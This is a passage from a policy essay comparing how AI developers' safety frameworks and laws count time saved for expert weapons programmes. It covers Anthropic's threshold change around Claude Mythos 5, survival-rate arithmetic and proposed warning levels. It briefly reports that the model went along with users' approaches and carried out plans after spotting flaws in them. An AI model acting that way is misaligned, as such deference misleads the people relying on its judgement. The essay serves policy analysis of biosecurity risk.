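For now, Anthropic tests only for effects on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and able to speed up all the other threats. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as would be expected and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much. In that case, automation must also be a plausible cause, and still greater acceleration must seem likely.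 No equivalent figure exists for weapons. The wording also covers only large, top-tier teams, so it excludes a group with twenty competent scientists and a few million dollars, however much AI speeds up the group's work.

In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not evidence of that. The same rule would be a mistake for weapons. If sanctions halve the pace of a weapons programme and AI doubles it again, the programme runs at its old speed, but the remaining work would take twice as long without AI. That saving counts in full if uplift is defined as the difference from the baseline without AI.

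In February 2026, Anthropic concluded under this threshold that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, with access to some unpublished material, and did not think that the risk report adequately supported it.

### The judgement on Mythos 5

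Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 about two weeks after rewriting the weapons threshold. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold but was close to it, and that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that it could probably accelerate expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

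A model that does this would very likely have met the version 3.0 threshold as written, and perhaps the 2025 threshold too. Anthropic's change looks more like a decision that helping experts work faster should not be enough to meet the threshold than an attempt to clear one particular model, although the timing invites that suspicion. The company had announced in April that it would probably revise the wording, and had conceded that earlier models already met it on a literal reading. Outsiders can still disagree with the decision even if they accept that Anthropic made it in good faith.

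Anthropic's strongest evidence that the model might cross the threshold came from a harmless exercise in planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked for 16 hours with a partner skilled at using AI. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than any team with one, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. This is weak evidence because, with only six teams, a random ranking would put teams without a specialist in the top two places one time in five.

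Expert graders in the exercise also estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams took two. Nobody timed a team without AI, so the saving of about 70 working days is only a judgement. In a six-year project, saving that time once would raise the chance of surviving from 22% to 24%. If the project needed ten such plans, one after another, the chance would rise to 44%. The exercise ended with a written plan, so it doesn't show how often a team would have to return to planning after a failure in the laboratory.

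Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that experts considered truly novel, and its strategic judgement was poor. It went along with whatever approach the user suggested, carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them, and did not account for how errors add up over a long programme. Anthropic also noted that AI tends to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

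These are good reasons to doubt that the model can replace a world-leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it can speed up a team that already has one, since the specialist can supply the ideas and reject the bad plans. Anthropic seems to agree, because it expects the model to be useful "even (or perhaps especially)" to experts in biology.

The company added protections even without a threshold crossing. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that block advanced biological research and pass such requests to a less capable model. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted users. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could still have a significant chance of getting at the unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the model. If a model crosses the threshold, version 3.4 of the policy commits the company to extending its existing protections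 to more uses, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and sharing them with policymakers. The company had therefore already done part of this. The policy's stricter standard, security good enough to keep out well-staffed attackers, is a recommendation to the whole industry and not a promise by Anthropic alone.

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic again accepted that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but concluded that they do not meet the threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside review of these reports but had not done so by then. Anthropic has since reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. The judgement that matters most for expert attackers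 therefore still rests largely on Anthropic's own reading of a few small exercises.

### Other developers

Most other companies' thresholds depend on whether AI enables someone to do something. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two biological thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it gave meaningful help that enabled a novice to create a known threat, and the higher one if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process without human intervention. If an expert would have succeeded in six years without AI and succeeds in eighteen months with it, AI has hardly enabled him in the usual sense of the word. OpenAI could read "enable" more broadly, but the wording doesn't require it to.

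OpenAI's framework treats time differently in other fields. A model meets the lower cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Skilled labour is one of the main bottlenecks, so a model that saves enough of it could meet the threshold even if every attack was already possible. A model meets the higher threshold for AI research if a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

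Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 counted uplift to attackers if it added to the expected harm on a severe scale. Time saved therefore counts if it makes a severe attack more likely or more frequent. But the biological and chemical threshold covered actors with low to medium resources, which leaves out the strongest states. The February 2025 version set one of its cyber thresholds at a tenfold reduction in the cost or resources of a high-impact attack. Saving time alone could have met that threshold, because cutting the working hours to a tenth would remove most of an attacker's costs.

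Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 set the strictest test. A model reached the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, and Meta would then stop development. Helping a patient attacker who could have succeeded without the model would not meet this test, however many years it saved him. The "high" level below it required significant uplift towards such a scenario, and Meta would not release a model that reached it. Meta explained this uplift as a significant improvement in performance on the key tasks, so much faster work might qualify.

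Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, set one threshold at a model that would enable a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably, and another at a model that would enable a moderately skilled hacker to find and exploit valuable new flaws. Neither threshold covers a model that only makes a skilled team faster. A separate threshold covers AI that fully automates AI research. Amazon mentioned faster weapons development as a danger of such AI, but only full automation would trigger the threshold.

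### What the law counts

The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to assess risks from weapons and cyber attacks, which it says include significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Six years of work is a barrier to a group deciding whether to begin. This wording is harder to apply to a state programme in its third year, which has already entered and will cause the same damage whether it finishes early or late. The word "includes" means the list is not exhaustive, and the code lets signatories define their own tiers of risk, so a company can count acceleration but can probably also choose to leave it out.

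California's Senate Bill 53 also leaves the thresholds to developers, but it defines the catastrophic risk they must address. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. For a weapons risk to count, the model must give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing the weapon.

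The definition applies whether or not the deaths would have happened anyway. If a model took four years off a project by doing work that would otherwise have required an expert, it may well have contributed materially, even if the team could have finished without it. In this respect the law is broader than Anthropic's threshold. But the law excludes information that is publicly accessible from other sources in a substantially similar form. That could exempt much of the help that saves experts time, such as finding and summarising published papers. It is less clear whether a new synthesis of two hundred papers is "substantially similar" to the papers themselves.

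The law counts a cyber attack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. State hackers who use AI to work ten times faster, but choose the targets and approve each important step themselves, fall outside that part of the definition.

Anthropic has proposed legal rules that would give priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control over AI, and to automated research that could "accelerate or amplify" any of these. As in the company's own policy, the rules would count acceleration from automating research in key fields, not from helping a particular team.

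| Threshold or definition | What it asks | Could time saved alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Substantial uplift to state programmes | Yes, by name |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significant help to expert-backed teams | Yes, read literally |
| Anthropic, since May 2026 | Substitution for scarce specialists | Only time spent finding a specialist |
| Anthropic, automated research | Dramatic acceleration of top-tier teams | Yes, but tests cover only AI research |
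| OpenAI, biological | Enabling novices or experts | Probably not |
| OpenAI, cyber (lower level) | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Added expected harm on a severe scale | Yes, if attacks become likelier or more frequent |
| Meta, 2025, "critical" | Uniquely enabling a catastrophe | No |
| Meta, 2025, "high" | Significant uplift towards one | Possibly |
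| Amazon, 2025 | Enabling people with limited skills | No |
| EU code of practice | Lower barriers or greater impact | If the signatory chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Material contribution to mass harm | Arguably, for weapons |

### The productivity objection

The Mythos Preview card gives the best reason for leaving time saved out of a threshold. Every useful tool saves time, so if that is enough to cross the threshold, every good model crosses it, and developers can no longer use it to identify which models need stronger protection.

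Counting time saved for experts would also make safeguards a greater burden on honest users. A filter aimed at novices can block requests that few working scientists need to make, but help that would speed up a weapons expert would often speed up a medical researcher too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from toxic components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like this kind of research, so a company that tried to deny them all acceleration would also have to deny it to researchers across much of biology.

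If the objection ruled out counting time savings of any size, it would also rule out counting other kinds of help, since every useful tool gives some of those too. Developers deal with that by requiring the help to be "significant" or "meaningful", and they can do the same with time. At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, an AI system that takes a month off a six-year project raises the project's chance of surviving to completion from 22.3% to 22.8%. Taking off four and a half years triples that chance. A threshold could easily exclude the first saving and include the second.

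The objection also rests on equating a worker's productivity with a project's speed. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview raised its staff's productivity far more than it sped up the company's research. Most models make experts more productive, but few, if any, can cut a six-year project to eighteen months. A threshold based on the length of the whole project would therefore exclude most of the models that worried Anthropic in April.

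In their threat assessment for 2026, which Anthropic cites, the American intelligence agencies judge that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes already have experts who would benefit from acceleration, and a threshold for novices does not cover them.

But this doesn't show that saving states time matters as much as supplying a missing skill. The record of known state programmes suggests that outside interference occurs at a rate of about 0.04 a year. At that rate, shortening a programme from six years to eighteen months raises its chance of surviving only from 79% to 94%. A state can also often build or steal its own AI system. The case for counting time is stronger for groups that have skilled people but no safe territory, and most of the thresholds don't fully cover those groups. They are too capable for the novice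 threshold, and under Anthropic's present wording, a model that helps them crosses the higher one only if it replaces a specialist they lack.

### A minimum saving

Developers could count acceleration only above a fixed factor, as they have already done outside weapons work. For AI research, Anthropic has used a factor of two and OpenAI a factor of five. Google DeepMind's former threshold for the cost of cyber attacks used a factor of ten. These figures differ, which suggests that nobody has derived them from a common principle.

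A factor is easy to state, but the same factor has very different effects on different projects. At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, halving a one-year project raises its chance of surviving from 78% to 88%, while halving a six-year project raises it from 22% to 47%. The number of years saved is a better guide. If a project of fixed length T becomes one of length T′, its chance of surviving is multiplied by

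e^(−hT′) / e^(−hT) = e^(h(T − T′))

which depends only on the hazard rate and the years saved, T − T′. To double the chance, AI has to save (ln 2)/h years. That is about eight months for a group that police are hunting, with a hazard rate of 1 a year, and 2.8 years at a rate of 0.25. For a state at 0.04 it is 17 years, longer than three of the five programmes in the earlier table lasted. A rule that counted any saving of three years would therefore be roughly right for a vulnerable group and too strict for a secure state. A developer would need to name the attacker it has in mind before choosing a number.

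A developer could also set a deadline, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 threshold for novices, and ask whether a team could finish within, say, two years with AI but not without it. This test is simple, and researchers can imitate it in a trial. But it can count a small saving and miss a much larger one. With a two-year deadline, a model that cut a project from 25 months to 23 would count, while one that cut it from ten years to three would not.

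### A limit on added harm

Google DeepMind's more recent wording is based on how much expected harm the model adds, so it avoids choosing a number of years. Suppose capable teams begin a certain kind of attack once every fifty years on average, a successful attack kills a million people, and half of the teams would succeed if nothing stopped them. At a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, cutting the work from six years to eighteen months raises the chance of success from 11% to 34%, which adds about 4,600 expected deaths a year. At a rate of 0.04, the same saving adds about 1,600, because fewer of the slow teams would have been stopped.

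This approach has the great advantage of treating time saved and newly enabled success alike, so a developer does not have to decide whether AI "enabled" a team that might have finished anyway. It also needs no special rule for the productivity objection, because a tool that saves everybody a few hours adds almost nothing to the total.

A limit on added harm depends on uncertain inputs. The estimate falls from about 46,000 deaths a year to 460 if teams begin an attack once in five hundred years rather than once in five. Experts disagree at least that much about rare attacks, and a developer that wants to release a model can choose the estimates that suit it. The limit therefore works only if the developer publishes its assumptions and outsiders can challenge them. A test of substitution also depends on judgement, but outsiders can at least compare the work of people with and without a specialist.

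Under Anthropic's policy, most acceleration doesn't affect whether a model needs stronger protection, but it does affect whether that protection is good enough. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic says that once AI reaches the novel-weapons threshold, developers should argue convincingly that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Saving attackers time raises that likelihood if it lets more teams finish.

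### Warning levels

A developer could also keep substitution as its highest threshold and act on acceleration earlier. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes this in response to the Mythos 5 card. It notes that companies already make many protective decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and suggests warning levels between the novice and novel-weapons thresholds, based on how much AI reduces bottlenecks.

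Focusing on bottlenecks makes sense because AI shortens a project only when it speeds up work on the critical path. An assessor would have to know which steps are on that path for a given kind of attack, and that information would probably be too sensitive to publish in detail. Once AI has shortened the slowest step, another becomes the bottleneck, and the warning level needs revising.

Anthropic treated Fable 5 much as if it had reached a warning level. It added filters for advanced biology because of what the model might do for expert teams. But it made that decision for a single model, after seeing the results. If the policy had set a warning level beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether the model had reached it and whether the filters were the response Anthropic had promised.
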